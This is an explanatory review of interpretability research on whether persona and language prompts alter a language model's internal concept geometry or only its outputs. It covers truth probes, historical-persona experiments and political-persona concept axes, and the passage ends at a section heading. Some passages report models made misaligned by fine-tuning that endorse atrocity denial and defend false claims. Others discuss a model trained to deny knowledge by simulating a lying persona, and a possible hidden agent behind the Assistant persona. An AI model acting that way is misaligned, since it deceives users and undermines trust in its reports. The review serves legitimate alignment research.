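# Whether persona and language switching changes a language model's internal representations or only its outputs

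## What it means for a prompt to change a model's internal representations

What a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes depends on the role a user gives it. A model with no special instructions will state that the Earth orbits the Sun, but the same model will assert the opposite when told to answer as Aristotle. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) starts from this contradiction. The paper uses a short paragraph of instructions for each role. The one for Charles Darwin places him in Victorian England around 1882, requires cautious scientific prose, rules out any knowledge of DNA and forbids breaking character.

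A persona prompt instructs a model to answer as a given person or kind of person. Its effect on the model's answers is much easier to observe than its effect inside the model. When told to answer as Aristotle, the model may process the claim about the Earth and the Sun just as before and change only the last step, choosing what to output. Or the instruction may change how the model's concepts relate to one another, and that change may lead to Aristotle's answer. A transcript would look the same in both cases.

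### Why some internal change is certain

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its lists holds 4,096 numbers. The list that a model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as

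$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h with subscript ℓ−1 is the input to layer ℓ. The attention step, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, and its input h′ is the sum of the first two terms. Each layer adds to a running total, called the residual stream, rather than replacing it.

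A persona prompt changes a model's internal representations through attention. When an instruction to be Aristotle comes before a question, the attention step at every layer can carry information from the instruction into the tokens that follow. The word "Sun" in the question therefore has a different activation than it would in a conversation without the persona.

A persona prompt trivially changes something inside a model, because every prompt alters some activations. It never alters the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what the attention and MLP steps do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. The function is real-analytic,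 a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weight settings. One setting that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility, and a random start followed by ordinary training has probability zero of landing on the thin set. Billions of comparisons across six models found no two prompts with the same activations. The guarantee does not cover deliberate choices such as quantisation, which rounds the numbers coarsely.

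The theorem sets no minimum size for the difference, so it covers an added comma as well as an Aristotle persona. Measured differences vary greatly with layer depth. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under different instructions and compared the activations. The normalised squared distance was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers and between 0.1 and 1 near the top. A change of that size matters for personas if it affects the parts of an activation that carry concepts such as truth or goodness.

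### Concepts as directions

Most work on the subject assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Under this assumption, moving the point along a certain line would, for example, make the represented content better or worse, depending on which way it moves. In the strongest version, as Barez and colleagues formulate it, an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

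The strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Many other concepts behave like directions, at least in the models and layers where researchers have looked. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim that a concept is a direction is well defined only for a specified model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. A phrase like "the truth direction" leaves these details implicit.

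The usual recipe for finding a direction is a difference in means. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, built 33 concept axes for Llama 3.1 8B, including good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. For each axis they chose ten pairs of opposed words. They placed every word in five short prompts, such as a request to define it, recorded the activation at the final token and averaged the five results. The axis is then

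$$\mathbf{a}_{c} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(\mathbf{h}_{c}(\mathrm{pos}_j)-\mathbf{h}_{c}(\mathrm{neg}_j)\right)$$

where h(pos) and h(neg) are the averaged activations of the two words in a pair. Averaging over pairs washes out whatever is peculiar to one of them and keeps what all ten have in common. The subscript c stands for the condition under which the model ran, for instance with the instruction "Respond as an American conservative Republican" or with none. It is easy to overlook and matters a good deal, because a researcher can compute an axis once and use it everywhere, or compute it afresh under each persona.

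The same arithmetic works for characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play many roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the responses in each role to get a vector for that role. They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from the default assistant's mean activation. The difference is a direction that measures how assistant-like a model currently is.

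Researchers compare directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Kozlowski and colleagues compute it between pairs of axes to see how two concepts relate, and between a word and an axis to see where the word falls on that axis. Researchers call these angles, together with the distances among the items placed along the axes, the geometry of a model's concepts.

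### What probes, steering and patching can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient and adds the products to get a truth score. If it also correctly classifies statements that weren't in its training data, then a flat boundary in activation space separates true statements from false ones. This doesn't establish whether later parts of the model use that boundary.

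Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that align with a truth probe also affect the model's answers. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B, in a task that instructed the model to answer deceptively. They broke its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained so that only a few of its many features are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, then again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with about 6 per cent for features that ranked high for the probe alone and 1 per cent for random ones. When the team ranked features on one half of the statements and measured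 the effect on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12 per cent against 8.5.

A representation can also influence a model's output even when a probe recovers little information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, the tokens that cover the objects influence the model's count, though a probe recovers the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe recovers the count accurately from tokens that no longer influence the output.

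Failures to decode information are just as easy to misread. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The information was linearly decodable, but in terms of whose piece was on each square rather than its colour, which the researchers had tried first.

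A probe can also track a property that is merely correlated with the intended one. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may partly track coherence, or how likely a statement is to occur in text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers to simple science questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything the wrong way round. After a few exchanges, the wrong answers fell on the "factual" side. They plausibly suggest that the direction had tracked something like the appropriate answer, which is ordinarily the true one. Role-play can also make the appropriate answer differ from the true one, so a change in a probe's output under a persona does not by itself show that the model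 represents facts differently.

Steering tests directly whether a direction influences the output, by adding it to the activations while the model runs. Kozlowski and colleagues add a vector a third as long as the activation itself. Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end of their axis and found them more likely to take on other identities. Such an effect shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. One direction is enough to make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but other structures may also represent refusal. The effect may also depend on context. In some of Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the same steering changed behaviour in opposite ways at different points.

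The token at which the push is applied also matters, because pushing toward "good" just before the model chooses between the words "good" and "bad" comes close to setting the answer directly. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore counted only the effects of pushing along one axis on ratings along another.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, one could store the activation at the last token of the question when the model answers as Aristotle, and put it in the corresponding place in a run without a persona. If the answer changes from yes to no, the stored activation is enough to produce Aristotle's answer from that layer onward. Patching is good at finding where information takes effect but poor at identifying what the information is, since the copy carries everything in the activation, including style and, in late layers, perhaps the already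 chosen word "no". A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the rest of the run is still computed from the original prompt, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte note of their own patches, and later layers can draw on those unpatched tokens.

### Five things a comparison could find

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations for several thousand words or statements, once without a persona and once with one. The two sets of activations will differ. They could differ in at least five ways, only some of which amount to a change in the model's concepts.

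A prompt may cause no relevant change in the model's representations. The activations may differ in ways related to Victorian prose, for example, while every statement keeps its position on the true–false axis. In that case, whatever changes the answer happens between the representation of the claim and the choice of words.

A prompt may shift every item's representation by the same vector d. Axes recomputed as differences in means would then stay the same, because (h(pos) + d) − (h(neg) + d) = h(pos) − h(neg). A persona prompt that did this would add a constant marker, such as "speaking as Aristotle", to everything the model processes without changing the relations among concepts. The cosine between a single word and an axis can still change, because the word's vector has changed.

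A prompt may rotate the whole representation space. This preserves all distances and angles, but it can still affect behaviour because the weights of later layers are fixed and respond to particular directions.

A prompt may change the angles between concept axes, which is reorganisation in the full sense. If the traditional–modern axis rotates toward the good–bad axis, the model represents everything traditional as slightly better, including items that no one tested.

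Finally, single items may move along axes that don't change. The claim that the Sun circles the Earth might shift toward "true" while the true–false axis keeps its angles with all the others. This differs from the previous case only in degree. If an axis is built from ten pairs of words and one of those words moves by some vector, the axis moves by a tenth of that vector. When enough of the defining words move, these small shifts add up to a new axis.

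### A worked example in two dimensions

Let the axis from bad to good be (1, 0) and the axis from modern to traditional be (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, so how traditional an item is doesn't affect how good it is. A probe for goodness, trained before any persona is introduced, measures an item's first coordinate.

If every point shifts by (0.75, 0), both ends of each axis move together, so the recomputed axes are still (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their cosine is still 0. But the probe now scores every item 0.75 higher, as though they had all improved.

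If we undo that change and instead rotate everything anticlockwise by 60°, the goodness axis becomes (0.5, 0.87) and the tradition axis becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives −0.435 + 0.435 = 0, so the cosine is still 0 and the two concepts are as unrelated as before. The old probe's reading for the goodness axis falls by half to 0.5, while its reading for the tradition axis is −0.87. It now mainly detects modernity, though it is still labelled "goodness".

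A shear works differently. Suppose it leaves the goodness axis at (1, 0) and moves the tradition axis from (0, 1) to (0.75, 1). The tradition axis now has length √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25, and its cosine with the goodness axis rises from 0 to 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, so tradition and goodness are now related. The old probe still gives a purely good item the same score, so that score can't be used to detect the change.

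A researcher who has only the old probe would see the score for "heirloom", which was at (0, 1), rise from 0 to 0.75 under a persona. At least four changes would produce that score. The table lists them, along with the scores for "kindness", which was at (1, 0), and "gravel", at (0, 0).

| Change | "heirloom" | "kindness" | "gravel" | Cosine between recomputed axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything displaced by (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
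| Everything rotated clockwise by 48.6° | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Shear sending (0, 1) to (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "heirloom" alone moved by (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Testing more words rules out some possible changes to the representations, but no number of words is enough to identify which change occurred. For example, rotating every point clockwise by 36.9° and enlarging everything by a factor of 1.25 changes the first coordinate of a point (x, y) to x + 0.75y, just as the shear does. The probe therefore gives every word the same score under both changes, even though the rotation and enlargement leave the cosine at 0 while the shear raises it to 0.6.

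To tell them apart, researchers have to recompute the axes under the persona and compare the angles between axes, as Kozlowski and colleagues do. These angles don't reveal displacements, rotations or the movement of a single word, as the last column shows, so a convincing study needs both measurements. Real prompts may also mix several of these changes, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte separate by fitting increasingly flexible maps, starting with plain displacements.

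The plane is misleading in one respect. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine typically around 0.02 in size. A cosine near 0 between two real concept axes is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concepts separately for any reason other than chance. A change from 0 to 0.6 would be very large by comparison.

### Three positions

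The fixed-structure view is that a persona or a language changes what a model says but leaves its concepts largely as they were. Its main support comes from Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments with historical role-play. Kozlowski and colleagues argue for the reorganisation view, that adopting a viewpoint changes the relations among the concepts themselves. The shared-core view is that all contexts use one set of directions and each context adds components of its own. This view is partly based on Lu and colleagues' work, which placed hundreds of roles in a common space.

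## The view that a persona changes what the model says and leaves its concepts in place

On the fixed-structure view, a model generates what a character would say from a representation of the world that the character doesn't share, and that representation stays the same when the character changes. For example, to write a Darwin who has never heard of DNA, the model needs information about what DNA is, roughly when biologists discovered it and which remarks would reveal knowledge of it.

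A model also has to keep characters' beliefs separate from the facts within a single paragraph of a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example, partly written by a model, in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job. She doesn't know that he has been pursuing it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story, a model has to keep track separately of what Linda believes, what David wants and who is really after the job. If taking Linda's point of view overwrote the facts, the next sentence about David would be wrong. Sharing concepts across personas also saves capacity. The people whose writing goes into a training set disagree about some things but agree about far more, so a model with limited capacity does better to store one account of the world, with notes on who rejects which parts of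 it, than a separate account for each writer.

This argument shows that the model must keep the facts somewhere, but that could be in the weights, which no prompt alters, while the activation for "Sun" changed to match Aristotle's view. The argument is much weaker for values. Imitating a conservative requires knowing what conservatives approve of, but the imitation doesn't depart from an agreed fact about how good tradition is, because there isn't one. The fixed-structure view is therefore most likely to be right about truth and falsehood, if it is right at all.

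### How far the theories of role-play go

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character instead of crediting it with beliefs. For example, a model whose training data end in 2021 might name France as the current football world champions after Argentina has won the 2022 tournament. On their account, the model is playing a well-informed person in 2021. The error comes from what the model has learned rather than from the character it is playing.

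That distinction fits the fixed-structure view, since it separates a stock of information from the roles that draw on it. But the account is mainly a recommendation about how to talk about chatbots, and it implies nothing about activations. On this account, there is also no authentic character behind the roles. In a game of twenty questions, a model that is supposed to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

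In the persona selection model described by Marks and colleagues, a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They hold that post-training mostly changes which persona the model selects and leaves its concepts largely unchanged. As evidence, sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work afterwards. Features that are active when the model reads sycophantic or sarcastic behaviour also make the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic when researchers inject them. In one study they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. They warn that representations built from scratch in post-training may be harder to interpret, in which case current methods would mostly find the reused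 ones.

The fixed-structure view requires more than a shared vocabulary, because the angles between the shared directions could still differ between personas. The persona selection model allows for such differences. It also allows a character's ignorance to be real. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If the model is trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who can truthfully deny it, whenever the subject comes up.

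Their main uncertainty is about the model's goals. The model could be an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask, a neutral simulation engine with no aims of its own, or something in between. They don't settle on either extreme, and fixed concepts would be compatible with both. Their example of a fictional character who says that water boils at 50°C is more useful here. The writer may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may not have known the correct temperature. The fixed-structure view implies that when a model voices Aristotle's errors, they are like the writer's deliberate error.

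### Fifteen personas and their false beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues tested that claim on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the work on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. Ten of their fifteen historical personas are named figures, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler, which avoid the problem that a famous person may have disagreed with the common views of their time.

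For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 on matching topics that the person would have known to be false. Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both statements are false, so a difference in how the model represents them should come from the persona's opinion and not from their truth. The team calls the two sets "era-believed" and "era-false", but this section uses "believed falsehoods" and "rejected falsehoods" because they are easier to tell apart.

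They induced the personas in several ways. They used a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation. They also put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, covering details such as birthplace and education but not the name. In addition, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each persona on 300 answers in character, which changes the weights. When asked who it was, Llama with a system prompt answered in character every time, and the fine-tuned models did so 98 per cent of the time. With 32 biographical facts, the rate was only 50 per cent.

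A truth probe trained on the model without a persona then scored every statement. The table shows how much each method changed the raw score at layer 30 of Llama's 80 layers. Simple truths, such as that the Sun is larger than the Moon, score around +2 at this layer.

| Statements | System prompt | 32 facts in context | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truths from any era | −2.38 | −3.26 | −2.55 |
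| Truths the persona would have known | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Rejected falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| Believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |

Under every method, all four kinds of statement moved toward the false end, but believed falsehoods moved least. After fine-tuning, they had barely moved and still scored −1.44, on the false side of the probe's boundary.

### Selective protection

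Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the protection gap:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

For the system prompt at layer 30, the gap is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. At layer 56, the layer used for comparisons with other kinds of training, the gap is 0.86 for prompting, 0.93 for fine-tuning and 0.46 for facts in context, and it is positive for all 15 personas under each method. The effect is less uniform in Qwen. With 32 facts in context, the gap is positive for 13 of the 15 personas and negative for Machiavelli and a Victorian spiritualist.

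A gap of 0.86 is less at odds with the claim that role-play changes little inside the model than it sounds, partly because the gap compares two falls and so can be large even if no statement's score rises. The scale also matters. To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is the average for a set of false statements and 1 is the average for a set of true ones. On that scale, fine-tuning a persona raises the scores of the falsehoods it believes by only 0.05.

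For prompting on Llama, the rescaled lift appears only in a plot, without a number. On Qwen, the rescaled gap for prompting is 0.033, and it is positive for only nine of the fifteen personas. The Llama figure can be roughly estimated from one of the other training methods, which has a gap at layer 56 of 0.56 in raw points and 0.04 after rescaling with the original probe. The full distance from false to true is then about 14 raw points, so prompting's 0.86 raw points would be about 0.06 after rescaling. This assumes that the original probe also produced the 0.56, but the result is close to the Qwen figure.

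The same movement looks larger when measured against the statements about each era. Without a persona, truths that the persona would have known score about 1.5 points above believed falsehoods at layer 30. Prompting narrows that gap by 0.70 and fine-tuning by 0.93. A persona therefore changes the part of the activation that the truth probe reads, and it affects some claims more than others. These results contradict the strictest version of the fixed-structure view, that statements keep their places and only the choice of words changes. They still allow the weaker claim that the places change modestly and falsehoods stay on the false side.

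It is less clear that the gap comes from adopting a persona. On Llama, biographical facts about the right person gave a gap of 0.88 at layer 30. Facts shuffled together from the other personas gave 0.67, about three quarters as much, and encyclopaedia-style facts unrelated to any persona gave about 0.33. The gap was also 0.88 with ten facts in context, when the model answered as the person only a quarter of the time, and it didn't grow as that rate doubled. Much of what the probe picks up on Llama may be a general tilt toward old-fashioned claims. On Qwen, the shuffled and encyclopaedic facts produced no protection, which favours the view that the effect depends on the persona.

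Two further results support the fixed-structure view. If the model fully adopted Darwin's outlook, modern truths he would have rejected, such as continental drift, should look less true in its representations. Sturgeon and colleagues compared these with truths he would have accepted and found no significant difference under prompting, facts in context or fine-tuning, though they had not matched the statements closely by topic. They also trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods that a person of Darwin's time would have believed from those he would have rejected. The probe was 95 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. The angle alone is weak evidence in a space this large, but together with the accuracy it means that the model has information about what such a person would have believed that isn't just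 a rough copy of its information about what is true. A model would need this separate information to voice Darwin's errors while keeping track of the facts.

### Training that goes deeper than a role

Fine-tuning can affect the truth direction much more than these personas did. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful material begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues produced this in Llama by training it on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice. When they scored false claims on thirteen subjects, denials of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators had moved 0.28 of the way from false to true, while ordinary factual errors had moved 0.01.

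They also tested whether the models would defend a false claim. They presented the claim as the model's own previous answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the response defended the claim. On Llama, fine-tuned personas defended it 14 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the misaligned model. When a follow-up question depended on the claim, the personas used it in their reasoning 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for misaligned models from three families.

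The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. With the same recipe and 7,049 examples each, a model trained to be Ada Lovelace lifted her false beliefs by 0.17 and defended 3 per cent of them, while the figures for a misaligned model were 0.44 and 46 per cent. However, the personas were scored on the mistaken beliefs of their time and the misaligned models on atrocity denial, so some of the difference may come from how far each kind of claim could move.

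Character training does not fit the division between harmless roles and harmful corruption. Open Character Training (Maiya and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a written description of a character and on the model's own reflections in that character. When Sturgeon and colleagues used this method to give Llama historical personas, the model defended the personas' false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, more often than the misaligned model defended its own. The training also made truths that the persona would have rejected look less true, which ordinary persona fine-tuning had not done. The training material was no more harmful than before, so the depth of training seems to matter as well as the content.

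| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Movement toward "true" (0–1 scale) | Cosine with the original truth direction, layer 56 | Defends false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.20 (a gap, not a lift) | 0.40 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.58 | 56% |

To get the cosines, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new truth probe on each altered model and compared its direction with the original probe's. For fine-tuned personas, the cosine was 0.97 at layer 30 and 0.82 at layer 56. One of their tables exaggerates the difference from emergent misalignment by comparing the 0.97 with a 0.58 measured at layer 56. At that layer, the truth direction turned by about 35 degrees for fine-tuned personas, 55 for emergent misalignment and 66 for character training. The order is the same as before, but "stable" is too strong a word for a turn of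 35 degrees.

When a truth direction rotates, a lift might reflect the new direction rather than any movement of the claims. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gives a larger lift than the retrained one (0.48 against 0.29 for atrocity denial). For character training, the gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.04 with the original probe and scale, but rises to 0.39 with the original direction if only the scale is reset on the trained model. When the team removed the direction that separates believed from rejected falsehoods, 61 per cent of the gap remained. The persona's falsehoods do seem to have moved toward the truth, but how far depends heavily on how the scale is set. Sturgeon and colleagues also quote a lift of 0.124 for character training, but that figure is a gap at layer 30, so it can't be compared with the lifts of 0.05 and 0.28.

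They suggest that a prompt or light fine-tuning retrieves a character the model already has, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's associations among harm, authority and truth. Marks and colleagues instead explain emergent misalignment as another case of selecting an existing character. In their account, bad advice is evidence that the Assistant is malicious or careless, so training on it strengthens that version of the Assistant. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if a prompted Darwin is really the Assistant playing Darwin. Marks and colleagues consider such nested personas possible. A truth probe might then respond more to changes in the Assistant than to changes in the character it plays.

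*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* offers some evidence that a model can attach beliefs to one character. In its experiment, a model was trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes some claim even though the claim is false. The model acted on the claim only when the system prompt told it that it was Qwen3. The effect was weaker for harmful beliefs.

How much shallower prompting is than fine-tuning is still disputed. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that a two-sentence system prompt took GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B at least as deep into a persona as fine-tuning did. A reader of their post was sceptical because *Open Character Training* had found a large difference under adversarial questions. The protection gaps at layer 56, 0.86 for prompting and 0.93 for fine-tuning, are closer to what Berczi and colleagues found. The difference between either method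 and character training is larger.

### What the tests can tell apart

The low defence rate is the most intuitive evidence for the fixed-structure view and the easiest to overrate. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin said that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Sturgeon and colleagues note that this retraction stays in character, and interpret it as the model keeping the persona while giving up the belief. But they describe Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and a modest naturalist might well defer to experts on physics. We would therefore expect the same reply whether the model was drawing on information that the aether doesn't exist or only playing Darwin well.

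Firmness also complicates the test for misaligned models. The misaligned Llama defended 55 per cent of its false claims but only 35 per cent of ordinary truths. It withdrew many statements that it had no reason to doubt, so it was not simply stubborn about everything. It also defended false claims about harmless subjects at high rates, including subjects on which the truth probe had found almost no movement. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore treat the challenge as a measure of the model's commitment to whatever it has just asserted. Among the fine-tuned personas, the probe and the test agree weakly. Across 1,800 statements, those that training had moved further toward "true" were more likely to be defended, with a correlation of 0.15.

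Reasoning from a claim has the opposite weakness, since a model can do it on instruction. The tests come from earlier work on implanted facts, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, in which a Llama 70B model used false facts in its reasoning after only being prompted with them. A typical question asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at 450°F, the temperature at which the false fact said cakes bake. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It proposes testing with harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play. By that standard, the misaligned models' atrocity denial is stronger evidence than Darwin's aether, but it isn't decisive, because training that makes a model misaligned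 may also make it more willing to role-play.

Besides the possibility that the probe tracks coherence or likelihood, Sturgeon and colleagues note that its training examples were plain factual statements, whereas many believed falsehoods are plausible theories that educated people once held. They use "belief" as shorthand for what the probe and the tests measure and don't claim that the model literally believes anything.

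They trained the probe on bare sentences and applied it to chat-formatted text. On Llama, it still ranked true statements above false ones in the deeper layers, but did no better than chance in the shallow layers. The change of format also shifted all the scores up or down together, so they advise relying on gaps between scores rather than absolute values. That advice weakens one of their headline findings, because whether believed falsehoods remain "on the false side" depends on absolute values, which a shift in the whole scale could change. The protection gap is safer because a shift common to both kinds of falsehood cancels out.

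Sturgeon and colleagues did not recompute the truth direction for prompted personas. The cosines describe only models whose weights had changed. Every score under a prompt came from a probe fitted without one, so the scores can't be used to distinguish a rotated truth direction from a shift in the representations of the statements. The scores also don't measure concepts other than truth, such as how closely a model associates tradition with goodness when told to answer as a conservative.

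## The view that adopting a viewpoint reorganises the model's concepts

The fixed-structure view is harder to defend for values than for facts. Two people can agree on what a trade union is, who joins one and how it affects wages, and still disagree about whether unions are good, because one associates unions with fairness and strength and the other with coercion and decline. On the reorganisation view, a worldview consists largely of such associations, so a model that simulates a worldview has to change which concepts it associates with each other.

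The idea resembles conceptual role semantics, a theory that the philosopher Gilbert Harman set out in 1982. In this theory, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. If this is right, a socialist and a libertarian who both praise "freedom" have partly different concepts of it, and a model that can produce text from both viewpoints needs both sets of relations.

A model could express different viewpoints without reorganising its concepts if it kept one set of relations between them and a list of who approves of what. That list would be enough for abortion or gun ownership, on which people constantly state opinions, but less useful for "quilt", "harbour" or "apprentice", about which hardly anyone has published a partisan view. Tilting the traditional end of the modern–traditional axis toward "good" gives the model a conservative leaning on all of these words at once. Limited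 capacity favoured a single account of the world for facts, but for attitudes it may favour tilting a few axes over storing thousands of opinions.

### Why the angles between axes matter

Before chatbots became common, sociologists were comparing worldviews using word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built axes for class, race and gender from opposed words such as "rich" and "poor". Axes for unrelated concepts are roughly perpendicular, and a smaller angle indicates that the texts associate the two concepts. Researchers could train a separate embedding on each community's writing and compare the angles. A large language model learns from all the communities together, so any difference of this kind has to come from the prompt.

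The angles between semantic axes inside a large language model also track human associations. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They built 32 matching axes in two Llama models. A word's position on an axis correlated with its average human rating, at more than 0.3 for the weakest axis and more than 0.8 for the strongest. The cosine between two axes predicted how closely the two scales correlated in the survey.

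These axes overlap a good deal. If all 32 were perpendicular and equally long, any three directions could account for only about 9 per cent of their variation. The three most important directions accounted for over 45 per cent in the smaller model and over 33 per cent in the larger one. An unprompted model therefore already has a structure of associations, and these associations are close to those of an average American respondent. If the reorganisation view is right, a persona prompt will replace some of them with the persona's own.

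### Rebuilding the axes under each persona

Kozlowski and colleagues tested this with two one-sentence system prompts, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they also ran the model with no system prompt and with an instruction to be a helpful AI assistant. They started from the 10,000 most common English words and removed function words and the words that define the axes, which left 9,493. Under each of the four conditions, they recorded an activation for every word and rebuilt all 33 axes. They therefore compared the model's representation of a conservative's "tradition" with its representation of a conservative's "good", rather than a neutral "good".

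In Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 24 of 32 and with no system prompt, how far a word leans toward "liberal" is almost uncorrelated with how far it leans toward "good" (0.02 across the 9,493 words). The assistant prompt raises the correlation to 0.21, and the liberal persona raises it to 0.75. Under the conservative persona the relation reverses, and words that lean toward "conservative" also lean toward "good", with a correlation of 0.79.

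The angles between the axes are firmer evidence, because neither a uniform shift nor a rotation of the whole space can change them. The angle between the liberal–conservative axis and the good–bad axis is about 67 degrees under the liberal persona (cosine 0.39) and 118 degrees under the conservative persona (cosine −0.47), a difference of about 51 degrees. Without a system prompt, the two axes are close to perpendicular.

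This change may not show that the model's concepts were reorganised, because the instruction named the side the model was to take. A model that has learned only that people approve of their own party would tilt this axis too, and Kozlowski and colleagues agree that this is the easiest change to predict. The next largest changes, which involve collective–individual, soft–hard and feminine–masculine, are more informative because the prompts mention none of these contrasts.

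| Pair of concepts | Cosine, liberal persona | Cosine, conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| liberal and "us" (as opposed to "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| collective and good | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The conservative persona also weakly associates masculinity with strength (0.18). The pattern fits earlier research in political psychology, which attributes the American political divide partly to a conflict between equality and individualism and partly to one between strictness and care.

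A one-sentence persona prompt changes a limited set of relations between concepts and leaves most of the geometry intact. "Lawyer" remains close to "attorney" under both personas, and kind–cruel remains close to good–bad. The early layers hardly differ between conditions. The opposed partisan patterns appear about halfway through the model and strengthen in later layers. When the activations come from the whole question instead of only its last token, the changes follow a similar pattern but are about half as large.

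### Agreement across models and with partisan writing

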